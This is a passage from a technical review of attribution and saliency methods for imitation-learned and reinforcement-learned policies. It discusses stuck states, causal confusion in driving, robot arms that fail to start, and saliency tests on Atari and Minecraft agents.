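When a policy chooses between two actions, a softmax gives one of them the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the difference between the network's raw scores for the two. By the chain rule, the slope of p with respect to an input x is

∂p/∂x = p(1 − p) · ∂z/∂x.

The factor p(1 − p) shrinks towards zero as the policy becomes certain, but it is the same for every input at a given step. Converting each step's scores to percentages therefore cancels it, but averaging the raw scores first does not.

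Suppose that, apart from this factor, the scores for the agent with a 10% success rate add up to the same total at every step. Converting to percentages first gives 60.5%, as before. If the agent assigns its preferred action a probability of 60% at normal steps and 99% when it is stuck, averaging the raw scores first gives 24.1%. If those two probabilities are swapped, it gives 69.5%. The rollouts and the percentages at each step are the same in all three calculations.

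Jain and colleagues explain a softmax probability and seem to average before converting, so on rollouts their result would depend on whether a stuck agent is confident or hesitant. They had no reason to measure this on expert trajectories. Explaining the raw score z instead would remove this dependence.

### Agents that fail in different ways

Two agents can both succeed 10% of the time and still spend very different amounts of time stuck. ALFRED ends an episode after ten failed actions. This soon stops an agent that keeps walking into a wall, roughly as in the last row of the table, but not one that keeps turning left and right, because its turns don't fail. If both had the scores of the invented agent, the one walking into the wall would average about 27% and the one turning would average 60% or more.

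Two agents can also get stuck in different places, such as one at a wall and the other at an open fridge. To check whether this explains a difference in their average scores, one can score both agents on the frames from both sets of failures. If their scores are similar on the same frames, the difference in the averages comes from where they went. However, this check also gives each agent images and previous actions that it would not have produced itself.

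### Scores far from the training data

A gradient computed while the agent is stuck against a wall accurately describes the network at that input and can help explain why the agent keeps pushing. It does not necessarily show how the agent finds a mug, because the network's response to such an unfamiliar input may be an accident of training.

A stuck episode may also expose a real habit of copying the previous action, which can be hard to see in expert trajectories because copying usually gives the right answer there. To test for this habit, a researcher could replace the previous action at both normal and stuck steps and check whether the next predicted action changes. If it changes only at stuck steps, the 70% is a poor guide to how the agent does its chores.

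### Remedies

The table applies several remedies to the invented agent, with 170 stuck steps per failure.

| Remedy | 10% success | 60% success | 95% success | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 49.0% | 23.1% | Nothing |
| Equal weight for each episode | 57.1% | 33.7% | 17.3% | Differences in episode length |
| Cutting each episode when the agent gets stuck | 15% | 15% | 15% | Stuck steps and any later recovery |
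| Keeping one frame per stuck period | 16.5% | 15.5% | 15.1% | How long the agent stayed stuck |
| Keeping only successes | 15% | 15% | 15% | All failures, including their normal steps |
| Importance weighting towards expert states | 15% | 15% | 15% | States the expert never visits |
| Reporting normal and stuck steps separately | 15% and 70% | 15% and 70% | 15% and 70% | The single summary figure |

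Weighting by episode means averaging within each episode first. A failed episode then averages (30 × 15% + 170 × 70%) / 200 = 61.75%, and a successful one 15%. This helps a lot if most episodes succeed, but hardly at all if most fail. With only ten stuck steps per failure, it raises the average slightly, from 27.1% to 27.4%, because failures are then shorter than successes, so weighting by episode gives them more weight.

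Cutting an episode requires a rule for when the agent is stuck. A rule that cuts after ten unchanged frames leaves ten stuck steps in each failure, so the weakest agent still averages 27.1%. It would also miss an agent that turns back and forth, because its view keeps changing. If a robot never starts moving, the rule would remove nearly the whole episode.

Removing duplicates has a similar problem. If the agent alternates between two views, two frames remain per failure, and the average for the weakest agent rises from 16.5% to 17.9%. A loose threshold for "duplicate" would also remove normal steps in which the picture changes little, such as waiting for a microwave.

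Keeping only successful episodes leaves the weakest agent with 500 of its 3,200 normal steps, and leaves an agent that never succeeds with none. *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026), for example, starts from one successful rollout per task. Successes may also come from easier tasks. If the normal steps in failures scored 25% instead of 15%, the average over all normal steps would be 23.4%, but the average over successes alone would still be 15%.

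Importance weighting multiplies the score of each rollout state by d_expert(s)/d_policy(s), the ratio of how often the expert and the policy visit it. Stuck states get a weight of zero because the expert never visits them. If an expert trajectory also lasts 50 steps and every failure follows it for the first 30, the rollouts contain 3,000 steps from this early part but only 200 from the last 20 steps, so each late step needs ten times the weight of an early one. The usual formula for the effective sample size under unequal weights, (Σw_i)²/Σw_i², gives 1,087 for these 3,200 steps, before allowing for similar frames.

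The method does not work in the opposite direction. Every expert step scores 15%, so any weighted average of expert steps is also 15% and cannot match the rollout average of 60.5%.

Reporting separate figures for normal and stuck steps keeps the most information. If the stuck share is also reported, readers can see that the 37.4-point gap between the weakest and strongest agents comes entirely from their different stuck shares: 55 × (0.827 − 0.148) = 37.4. If a ranking requires a single figure, the same stuck share can be applied to every agent. At 20%, for instance, all three agents score 26%. The separate figures still depend on how "stuck" is defined, and the figure for stuck steps is imprecise if failures are rare.

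### How SVERL weights states

SVERL, short for Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning, deliberately uses the states a policy visits to explain agents that learn from rewards rather than demonstrations. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) measures how much each feature of a state, such as the agent's x coordinate, contributes to the agent's expected total reward. When a feature is hidden, the agent acts on the average of its action probabilities over the states it visits that match the remaining features.

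The global score weights each state by how often the policy visits it in the long run, rather than averaging over starting states only, which would put "undue attention" on those states. In a small grid where the best route goes east from one square and north from all others, the x coordinate scores 1.43 and the y coordinate 0.64. The x coordinate matters more because it is usually enough to determine which move is right.

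If the policy is poor, the choice of weights has the same effect as in the invented example. If an agent gets stuck and never leaves, the long-run weights fall entirely on the stuck states. Stuck states also affect the scores in other states, because they help determine how the agent is assumed to act when a feature is hidden.

SVERL can also explain the probability of an action instead of the reward. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) prove in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* that each feature's contribution then averages to exactly zero when states are weighted by how often the policy visits them, so this average gives no information. When some features are hidden, the action probability is averaged over the states that match the visible features. Averaging the result over all visited states gives the same overall mean whichever features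 are hidden. Revealing another feature therefore changes nothing on average, and Shapley values are weighted averages of such changes.

Suppose the weakest invented agent walks ahead with probability 1 when stuck and 0.4 at normal steps. Its overall probability of walking ahead is 0.896. The features together contribute +0.104 at stuck steps and −0.496 at normal ones, and weighting these by 82.7% and 17.3% gives zero. The contribution at stuck steps is small because this agent is usually stuck. Averaged over expert states, with the same baseline, the contributions would be −0.496. The percentages in MAEA don't cancel like this, because they ignore the sign of each score.

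Beechey and colleagues leave open which other state weights would be useful. Contributions to reward can have a non-zero average, but the researchers are unsure how to interpret that average.

Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, tested importance weighting in a related setting, where the states come from earlier versions of the agent. The true ratio of state frequencies is unknown, so they approximated it by dividing the current policy's probability of the recorded action by the earlier policy's probability of it. They used the weights to train a network that predicts how the agent would act with some features hidden. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, weighting reduced the network's error, but fresh data from the current policy reduced it more. In a grid with seven states, raw weights did worse than no weights,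 and weights rescaled to add up to 1 in each batch did best. Clipping extreme weights increased the error.

This shortcut would be hard to use with human demonstrations because nobody knows how likely a person was to choose each command. The ratio also doesn't account for how the agent reached a state. Two policies that act alike in front of a wall get a ratio of 1 there, even if only one of them ever walks up to it.

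### Attention in successful and failed rollouts

No published study appears to have compared a policy's attribution with and without stuck frames. The closest measurements compare attention in successful and failed rollouts. Attention weights set how a network combines information from different parts of its input, but a part with a high weight did not necessarily influence the action.

In *DTP*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied three vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are robot policies built on pretrained vision-language models, in the SIMPLER simulator. All three gave more attention to irrelevant parts of the image in failed episodes than in successful ones (p < 0.001). They rescaled every episode to the same length and found that the gap was clearest in the middle. But rescaling can line up very different situations. In the invented example, the middle of a success is step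 25, when the agent is still making progress, while the middle of a failure is step 100, long after the agent got stuck. Li and colleagues also collected a value at every step, so if their test treated these values as independent, the p-value is too small.

Their other experiments suggest that stray attention contributes to failure as well as resulting from it. Removing the distracting image regions raised the average success rate on four tasks from 29.2% to 37.5% for one model, from 6.2% to 11.5% for another and from 68.7% to 74.0% for the third. Removing random parts of the irrelevant area lowered the success rate for all three models.

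*Retrieve, Don't Retrain* (2026) studies a policy that pushes a T-shaped block to a target position and receives part of a similar demonstration at each step. It compares five successes and five failures at each of seven target angles absent from training. At every angle, the policy attended less to the predicted endpoint of its next movements in failures than in successes. At 0°, this attention was 2.99 times what evenly spread attention would give in successes, and 1.97 times in failures. The policy succeeded in 28% of its attempts at this angle, so weighting every episode equally would give an average of about 2.26, and keeping only successes would raise that by about a third.

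Attention to the block in the retrieved demonstration was higher in failures at 0° (6.62 against 4.32) but slightly lower at +30° (5.58 against 5.73). An average over all angles would hide this difference. In 25 of the 35 failures, the policy kept adjusting the block without finishing, and in the other ten it hardly moved the block. The attention figures combine both kinds of failure and include the steps before anything went wrong, so the effect of the stuck frames alone is unknown.

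## Policies that stand still in familiar states

The household agents that Jain and colleagues studied often got stuck in places the expert never visits, such as in front of a wall. A policy can also get stuck in a state that occurs many times in the demonstrations. For example, a driving policy may stop at a red light and never drive off, or a robot policy may never move the arm from its starting position. Driving data includes many cars waiting at red lights, and recordings of robot tasks often begin with the arm at rest.

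A policy is stuck when it does not leave a state, whether or not that state is out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data. A policy can stay forever in a position it has seen in every demonstration, or cross an unfamiliar room without trouble. The ratio d_policy(s)/d_expert(s) separates familiar stuck states from unfamiliar ones. It is infinite in front of the wall, because the expert is never there. If the expert spends 10% of its steps waiting at lights and the policy spends 80%, the ratio for waiting is only 8.

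### The brake light

Research on driving first explained how a policy can end up standing still like this. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose camera shows both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy trained on these images can predict braking from the light with very little error, but on the road it brakes only if the light is already on. The same network trained with the dashboard covered has to rely on seeing pedestrians instead, and it drives well.

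De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification; others call it causal confusion. Under teacher forcing, the light always matches the expert's braking, so the mistake does not show up even on held-out demonstrations. In a rollout, the light depends on the policy's own last action.

To test this, they used a simulated car that has to climb a hill (MountainCar), a one-legged robot (Hopper) and three Atari games. For each task, they trained identical networks on two versions of the same demonstrations. One version added the previous action to the observations, either as an extra number or as a symbol on the game screen. The other replaced the number with random noise or left out the symbol. All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out steps. The policies trained without the previous action approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew, while those trained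 with it needed many more demonstrations to do so or never did. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action had a lower validation loss but also a lower reward.

They also cite driving results by Wang and colleagues from the game GTA-V. A policy that received the car's past path predicted held-out steps better than one that did not (0.834 versus 0.989, lower is better). When driving, however, it covered roughly half the distance (144.92 versus 268.95) and had more collisions on average (6.49 versus 3.38).

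### Finding the causes by running the policy

If the light and the braking always occur together, recordings cannot show which one the driver was responding to. De Haan and colleagues therefore trained a single network to act with any subset of its inputs. They paired each training example with a random list of inputs to keep and set the rest to zero. There are 2^n subsets of n inputs, and each is a different guess about which inputs the expert uses.

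They then ran the policy in the environment with different subsets of inputs and recorded the total reward of each episode. They used linear regression to estimate how much each input added to the reward, and favoured subsets with high estimates in the next episodes. On MountainCar and Hopper, this procedure kept the true causes and dropped the previous action within a few tens of episodes.

An alternative was to ask the expert what to do in the states where the different subsets led to the most disagreement. This took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. However, running episodes gave better final results, and asking the expert did not help on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward.

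The method resembles attribution by masking, but it scores an input by the reward of a whole episode rather than by the change in one action. The network was also trained with missing inputs, so setting one to zero is less likely to disrupt its output. A weakness is that the method needs each input to represent a single variable. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three inputs with a random rotation, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with executed episodes and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. For the games, they first had to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers that they hoped would vary independently.

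*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a later method that needs neither rewards nor queries to the expert. It chooses which inputs to mask by controlling the state in which an episode starts. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the method never masks an input that influences the expert. They tested it on two simple control tasks.

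### Cars that do not restart

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla et al., 2019) reports a similar failure in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. The policies received one camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left". In the recordings, a stationary car nearly always stayed stationary at the next step, so low speed became a strong predictor of not accelerating. The policies stopped too often and had difficulty setting off again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

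A failed episode counted as inertia if the car stood still with no throttle applied for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures rose as the policies' training data increased from 2 to 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. Longer recordings added many more ordinary waits but comparatively few unusual situations.

The table gives their results on streets without traffic. Timeouts include episodes that ran out of time for other reasons.

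| Test conditions | Success, 10 hours of data | Timeouts, 10 hours | Success, 100 hours of data | Timeouts, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 97% | 1% | 96% | 2% |
| New weather | 99% | 1% | 99% | 1% |
| New town | 66% | 13% | 72% | 8% |
| New town and weather | 91% | 4% | 55% | 42% |

With 10 hours of data, the policy completed 91% of routes in a town and weather it had never seen, so it could usually drive in unfamiliar surroundings. With 100 hours, timeouts rose sharply only where both the town and the weather were new. The policy learned to stay still from the recordings, but here it seems to have stayed still mainly when the images were unfamiliar. An episode can therefore combine a familiar cue, such as zero speed, with an unfamiliar view.

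To address this, Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image. This encouraged it to use visual signs of how fast the car should be going, such as free road or a traffic light, instead of the speedometer. Some cars still failed to restart, but success in the new town and weather rose from 66% to 90% without traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic.

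### Causal confusion or distribution shift?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, do not accept that these failures are about causes. They point out that the policy in the experiments of de Haan and colleagues could observe every relevant variable, including the previous action, so no hidden factor distorted the relation between observations and expert actions. With unlimited data covering every state, and a network flexible enough to represent the expert, ordinary behaviour cloning would learn the right response.

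In their account, the policy comes to depend on a feature that predicts the expert's actions very well but behaves differently once the policy is in control. For example, a car approaching a yellow light brakes by mistake. It then receives "brake" as its previous action, which predicts more braking, so it keeps braking. This error is a form of distribution shift driven by feedback.

Their analysis also covers states that the expert visits, but too rarely. If d_policy(s)/d_expert(s) is at most C in every state, the policy's extra cost is at most TCuε, where ε is the error rate on expert steps and u, as in DAgger's guarantee, is the most that one wrong action can add. For fixed C and u, this bound grows linearly with the episode length T, not quadratically. Spencer and colleagues propose using a simulator to find which states the policy visits, then adjusting the training on existing demonstrations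 to match. This correction can use recordings of cars leaving a red light, but the demonstrations contain nothing it could use for an agent facing a wall that no expert faced.

Hidden causes remain a separate problem. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) gives an example with a single decision, so errors cannot compound. In the training conditions, two imitating policies scored 0.721 and 0.688 against the expert's 0.750, differences small enough to be mistaken for noise. If the hidden cause becomes more or less common, the learned response is wrong, and reweighting the recorded states cannot fix it. Hidden causes may also matter in CARLA, because the expert program knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian, while the policy had only one image.

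Several remedies avoid the dispute by targeting the particular cue. The method in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* assumes that the previous action is the misleading input, so it needs no trial episodes to identify it. Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, train the part of the network that handles past images to predict only how the action changes. Knowing the previous action then helps little by itself.

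Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) write in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* that no such fix has been shown to work on another instance of the problem. They found a new instance in small networks that learn to correct a robot's actions from an operator's interventions. If the network receives the robot's intended action as an input, it can cancel that action, which leaves it to learn the whole movement from a handful of corrections. Their solution was to leave that input out.

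### Robot arms that never start

The most detailed recent figures on standing still come from Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*. The task was to pick up a green ball, ignore two red ones and drop the green ball in a basket within 30 seconds. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations and ran them on a low-cost arm:

- ACT, trained from scratch, which predicts 100 actions at a time.
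- Diffusion Policy, also trained from scratch.
- SmolVLA, a small VLA pretrained on recordings from other robots.
- π0.5, a much larger pretrained VLA.

Cowling kept 25 demonstrations out of training and measured how far each policy's predicted actions were from the recorded ones. Cowling compared these errors with real performance, using 82 trained models and 930 rollouts.

When trained on the original recordings, Diffusion Policy stayed in its rest pose throughout 96% of rollouts and SmolVLA throughout 47%, while ACT and π0.5 started every time. Cowling's companion study, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), shows that in the failed starts the commands themselves typically stayed within 6 or 7 degrees of the starting position, so the motors were following the policy.

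A likely reason is that the recordings open with a pause before the operator moves, with a median length of 2.8 seconds. These pauses make up 17.4% of all frames, and holding still is the correct action during them. The held-out demonstrations contain the same pauses, so a policy that never starts does well on those frames. The operator eventually moves in every held-out recording, so none shows an arm that stays at rest until time runs out.

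Cowling then cut the pauses from the start of the demonstrations and trained Diffusion Policy again. In four pairs of settings with matching data and random seeds, successes rose from 2 in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70. Across all models trained on trimmed demonstrations, the arm failed to start in 9% of rollouts. Error on held-out demonstrations rose slightly, although the two sets of errors were measured on different frames.

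The trimmed and untrimmed models ran on different days. To check whether the equipment had changed, Cowling retrained an untrimmed model and tested it alongside the trimmed ones. It failed to start nine times out of ten. But two other untrimmed models, retrained with their weights averaged during training, started in 12 of 20 rollouts, compared with 2 of 20 for their earlier counterparts. Untrimmed recordings therefore do not always produce the failure, but two models are too few to tell whether averaging the weights caused the improvement.

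### Good predictions after the arm has moved

SmolVLA allows a closer look, because it started about half the time.

| Demonstrations | Never started | Success in all rollouts | Success once started |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22 of 40 | 2 of 40 (5%) | 2 of 18 (11%) |
| 25 | 28 of 40 | 4 of 40 (10%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| 50 | 8 of 40 | 21 of 40 (53%) | 21 of 32 (66%) |
| 100 | 17 of 40 | 14 of 40 (35%) | 14 of 23 (61%) |
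| 200 | 19 of 40 | 15 of 40 (38%) | 15 of 21 (71%) |

The overall success rate peaked at 50 demonstrations. With more data, the arm moved in fewer rollouts, but success held up in those where it did move, so the extra data does not appear to have damaged the policy's ability to handle the ball.

Cowling used Spearman's ρ, which compares two rankings and reaches −1 if lower error always goes with better performance. Across the SmolVLA models, held-out action error correlated only weakly with how often the arm started (ρ = −0.18), but strongly with success among rollouts that started (ρ = −0.81). The stronger correlation may partly reflect the number of demonstrations, since more data both lowers the error and improves the grasp. Among models trained on the same amount of data, held-out error did not predict overall success for any of the policies.

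Comparing models trained on 200 demonstrations avoids that difficulty. SmolVLA and π0.5 had nearly equal held-out errors, 4.98 and 5.11, over the same number of predicted actions. In rollouts where the arm started moving, SmolVLA succeeded 71% of the time and π0.5 73%. Across all rollouts, including those where the arm never started, SmolVLA succeeded 38% of the time and π0.5 73%. Four SmolVLA models trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different random seeds had held-out errors that differed by about 1%, but they started in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts.

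It is still unclear why only Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA froze. Both predict about 1.6 seconds of movement at a time, less than the typical opening pause, so many of their training examples consist entirely of holding still. ACT predicts 3.3 seconds, which usually includes the first movement. But π0.5 predicts no further ahead than SmolVLA and never froze.

Lighting also affected whether the policies started. The tests took place in dimmer light than the recordings. In brighter light, five untrimmed Diffusion Policy models started in 16 of 50 rollouts, compared with 2 of 50 for the same models in dim light. Five SmolVLA models started in 36 of 50 rollouts in brighter light and 32 of 50 in dim light. So the rest pose was familiar, but the camera images were not entirely familiar. These results come from one task, one arm and one laboratory, with ten rollouts for most models.

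### Pauses in the middle of a task

Robot arms also freeze after they have started moving. In *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025) studied simulated two-armed robots and a real three-fingered hand. They counted a robot as idle if its joints barely moved for a set number of steps. Idling occurred in 84.9% of their main policy's failed simulated episodes and in 90% of failed attempts to insert a real connector.

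In the simulated tasks, human operators had often slowed down before a difficult movement, such as grasping a glass, and the policy stopped at the same points. The real hand also idled, although it had learned from a simulated expert that did not pause. Chen and colleagues suggest that this happened because reality differed from the simulation, or because the hand's sensors could not distinguish neighbouring states. A robot that looks stuck may therefore be in a state much like its training data or in one unlike it.

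An episode can include idling but fail for another reason, so Chen and colleagues tested whether idling caused failures by moving the idle arm slightly back towards its starting position and letting the policy continue. Average success in simulation rose by 4.4 percentage points, and success at inserting the real connectors rose by 15 to 35 points. Some episodes had evidently failed because the policy got stuck, even though it could still finish the task once the arm was moved. The gain was smaller in simulated insertion tasks, where objects often ended up far from any position in the demonstrations.

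Removing small movements from the training data, together with executing more actions between observations, cut idling to 3.5% of failures, but it often lowered overall success, perhaps because precise work also consists of small movements. Trimming an opening pause is safer because the operator is not yet doing anything.

### Consequences for attribution

Cowling measured prediction error, not attribution, so the implications for attribution are inferred. Attribution scores on expert trajectories can reveal that a policy relies on a misleading cue. For example, if the brake light received most of the attribution whenever the driver braked, a researcher would have good reason to suspect a problem. For a robot arm, scores on the opening frames could show whether the decision to hold still depends mainly on the camera image or on the joint positions. Trimming those frames before the analysis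 removes that information.

The same attribution scores cannot show whether the cue traps the policy. Suppose a stationary car randomly either waits or drives off, choosing ten times a second with the same probabilities each time. If it waits with probability 98%, its chance of still being there after 30 seconds is 0.98^300, or 0.2%. If it waits with probability 99.8%, the chance is 55%. Multiplying the difference between the network's raw scores for the two actions by about 1.6 turns the first policy into the second. This multiplies every gradient by the same number, so each input's percentage of the attribution does not change.

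Rollouts supply the missing information only if the analysis keeps the ones in which the policy got stuck. Of the 107 rollouts in which untrimmed Diffusion Policy failed, 106 ended without the arm ever starting. The same happened in 94 of SmolVLA's 144 failures. Dropping these rollouts as uninformative would leave an average that describes how the policies reach for a ball, even though their most common failure was never starting to reach. Cowling recommends reporting failures to start separately from success after starting. Attribution scores can likewise be reported separately for normal and stuck steps.

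Familiar stuck states also make it easier to relate the expert and rollout averages. Episodes that never started took up at least 96% of the time in the untrimmed Diffusion Policy rollouts, while the opening pause made up 17.4% of expert frames. The rollout average can therefore be approximated by giving the expert's pause frames about 5.5 times their usual weight and reducing the weight of the rest to match. This assumes that the dimmer light and the slight drift of the arm do not change the scores.

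It would be useful to compare the SmolVLA model that started moving in 2 of its ten rollouts with the one that started in all ten, because they had the same training data and almost the same held-out error. A researcher could score both on the same opening frames and check whether one depends more on the resting joint positions. Cowling proposes a related test of the actions themselves, which shows each policy the opening frames of held-out demonstrations and measures whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second. If the results matched how often each model starts on the real robot, expert recordings could help detect this failure after all.

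## Game-playing agents analysed while they play

Unlike Jain and colleagues, researchers who study game-playing agents have mostly scored inputs on frames from the agent's own games.

The practice began with reinforcement learning, in which an agent plays, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to earn more of them. Often there are no expert recordings to analyse, and there is less reason to want them because the agent learns from states it reached itself. If an early version keeps running into a wall, those states enter the training data, and the lack of reward there favours actions that lead away from the wall. The training states still differ somewhat from those the finished agent reaches, because many came from earlier versions of the policy or from random exploratory moves.

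### Saliency maps from the agent's own games

An influential early example is the work of Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. They blurred a small patch of the current frame and measured

S = ½ ‖z(frame) − z(blurred frame)‖²,

where z is the list of raw action scores before the softmax. Repeating this across the frame gives a saliency map, a picture of which areas affect the decision. Their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time. While it lined up its winning shot, blurring the ball had little effect, which they took as evidence that the agent had memorised a predictable opponent.

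The comparison of agents at different stages of training, however, used frames from games played by fully trained agents, so that every version received the same scenes.

They also trained some agents to imitate a strong agent by predicting its actions, while a few pixels at the top of the screen displayed the correct action. Control agents saw random pixels there. Both groups scored at least as well as humans and looked alike when playing, but the maps showed that the first group relied on the hint, a dependence that had not yet caused any failures. Unlike the brake light in de Haan and colleagues' example, the hint presumably stayed correct during play, because the strong agent could compute it for every new frame.

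The maps were useful for weak agents too. Several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents responded to the corridors but not to the ghosts. This led Greydanus and colleagues to notice that the reward did not penalise being caught by a ghost.

### Testing what the maps seem to show

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers about reinforcement learning. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with a further experiment.

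To test such claims, they used ToyBox, a version of the Atari games that lets researchers edit the game's state, such as an object's position, and then redraws the screen. Unlike an image with a blurred patch, the redrawn screen is one the game could produce.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. When the bricks and the tunnel through them moved left, saliency weakened, and when they moved right, it strengthened. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern. If agents learn to aim at the tunnel, as is popularly claimed, saliency should have followed it in both directions.

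Amidar is a maze game in which the player earns points by covering new stretches of track while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to track its place in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less reward in every case, by varying amounts, but the score's saliency changed over time in almost the same way as before.

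Atrey and colleagues then correlated changes in reward with changes in saliency. The coefficients were 0.04 to 0.27 for saliency computed by masking whole objects, −0.10 to −0.02 for blurring, and 0.26 to 0.29 for gradients. Even the largest accounts for only about 8% of the variance. They describe all but one of the object-masking correlations as insignificant, although the p-values in their appendix are below 0.001 for three of the four. These p-values are unreliable because consecutive steps of a game are not independent. If the agent died early, they held its reward constant and set saliency to zero for the remaining steps. An early death therefore lowered both measures, which could produce some correlation by itself.

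The third claim was that the agent watches for nearby enemies. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, saliency measured by blurring rose slightly as enemies came closer, with correlations between distance and saliency of −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, with no consistent direction. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring possible explanations, but confirming one requires an experiment.

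### Were the altered games unfamiliar?

An altered game can be valid and still unlike anything the agent met in training. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes between states the agent reaches by following its policy, states it could reach by acting differently, and valid states that no sequence of actions can produce from the usual start.

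They created states of the last kind in Amidar by marking up to four stretches of track as already covered, or by moving the player's starting position. The agent then mostly stood still, and often the game ended before it had covered a single stretch. In one example, marking just one stretch cut its reward by a factor of ten. In the worst of these states, the network's activations were also unusually far from those in training states.

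Witty and colleagues used a different learning algorithm, so Atrey and colleagues' agent may have been less fragile. But a score that counts down from 3,000 never occurs in normal play, and Amidar's enemies follow a fixed schedule, so an enemy in a new place does not match the rest of the screen. Atrey and colleagues did not measure how much their altered games differed from the training states. Some of the lost reward may therefore come from a general response to strange screens, which may also have suppressed a real response to nearby enemies.

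The Breakout test counts against the claim that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels in general, since such an agent should do so wherever the tunnel is. The test does not rule out that the agent uses the tunnel in the place where it usually digs one, and this narrower claim may be enough to explain its ordinary games.

Agents can also cope with an unfamiliar scene. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) inserted an enemy fish into images of the submarine game Seaquest at a time and place where none appeared in training. The agent's attention moved to the fish, and the agent turned and fired. The shot had no effect because the fish existed only in the image, and the agent turned back and fired again.

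### A Minecraft agent that first imitated people

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) combined imitation with reinforcement learning in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*. They first trained a network to infer a player's key presses and mouse movements from the frames before and after them. They used this network to label about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet, then trained a policy on the labelled videos by behaviour cloning. In an hour of play, this policy made an average of 0.19 crafting tables, an early step towards better tools, while hired players made 5.44.

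Baker and colleagues then fine-tuned a smaller version on videos of the opening minutes of the game and trained it by reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe, over about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes. A penalty for departing from the imitation-trained policy helped the agent keep skills, such as smelting iron, that it could not use until later in the task. The final agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%.

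*Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) analysed a checkpoint that had been trained further with reinforcement learning after imitation. It describes that training and reports nearly the same success rates. Its results therefore do not describe a policy trained by imitation alone. The extra training also makes the agent's own episodes more informative, because they usually get through much of the task. Rollouts of the imitation-only policy would contain very little crafting to analyse.

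### Attention, ablation and saliency in VPT

The agent can look back over only 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds, but takes three to ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe. To find out how it keeps track of the task, Jucys and colleagues recorded its attention while it played in newly generated worlds. Their main plots cover the first 1,000 frames of an episode, up to the point where the agent makes a stone pickaxe. The researchers report consistent patterns across episodes.

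The agent attended mostly to the last three or four frames and to a few earlier ones, such as those showing a block of dirt breaking or a message announcing the new pickaxe. The researchers speculate that these earlier frames indicate which stage the task has reached. One attention head, a unit that selects which past frames to combine, attended to every fourth frame. It still did this when the researchers showed the agent the same frame 1,000 times, so the pattern did not depend on what was happening in the game.

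When the agent played with its memory erased at every step, it barely managed to chop one log and never crafted anything. This closed-loop test is stronger evidence than the attention plots that the agent needs its memory.

Testing every component in this way would have taken a lot of computation. One rollout takes about 15 minutes of processor time, and the agent chooses its actions at random according to their probabilities, so detecting a small change in behaviour may take hundreds of rollouts. In one early trial, for example, the agent received enough logs for a crafting table, threw them away and went to chop trees. This behaviour didn't appear again until more than 500 episodes later, which took about 125 hours of processor time.

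Jucys and colleagues therefore recorded one 300-frame episode and replayed it to the agent. At each frame, they set 8,192 attention outputs to zero, one at a time, and measured how much the probability of attacking, the action that also chops wood, changed. This resembles teacher forcing, except that the recording came from the agent's own play.

No single output made a difference when the probability of attacking was close to 0% or 100%, but some changed uncertain decisions. Jucys and colleagues found almost the same pattern with log probabilities, and concluded that the probability scale did not explain the pattern. But if p is the probability of attacking, the slope of log p with respect to the difference in raw scores is 1 − p, which also shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1. In front of a tree, p is often above 99.99%, so a sizeable change in the raw scores would be almost invisible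 on either scale. Measuring the raw scores directly would show whether the outputs really matter less when the agent is certain.

Gradient saliency maps in the appendix show the agent responding to the tree while chopping it. From a distance, the agent appears to respond more to the leaves than to the trunk.

### The villager under the leaves

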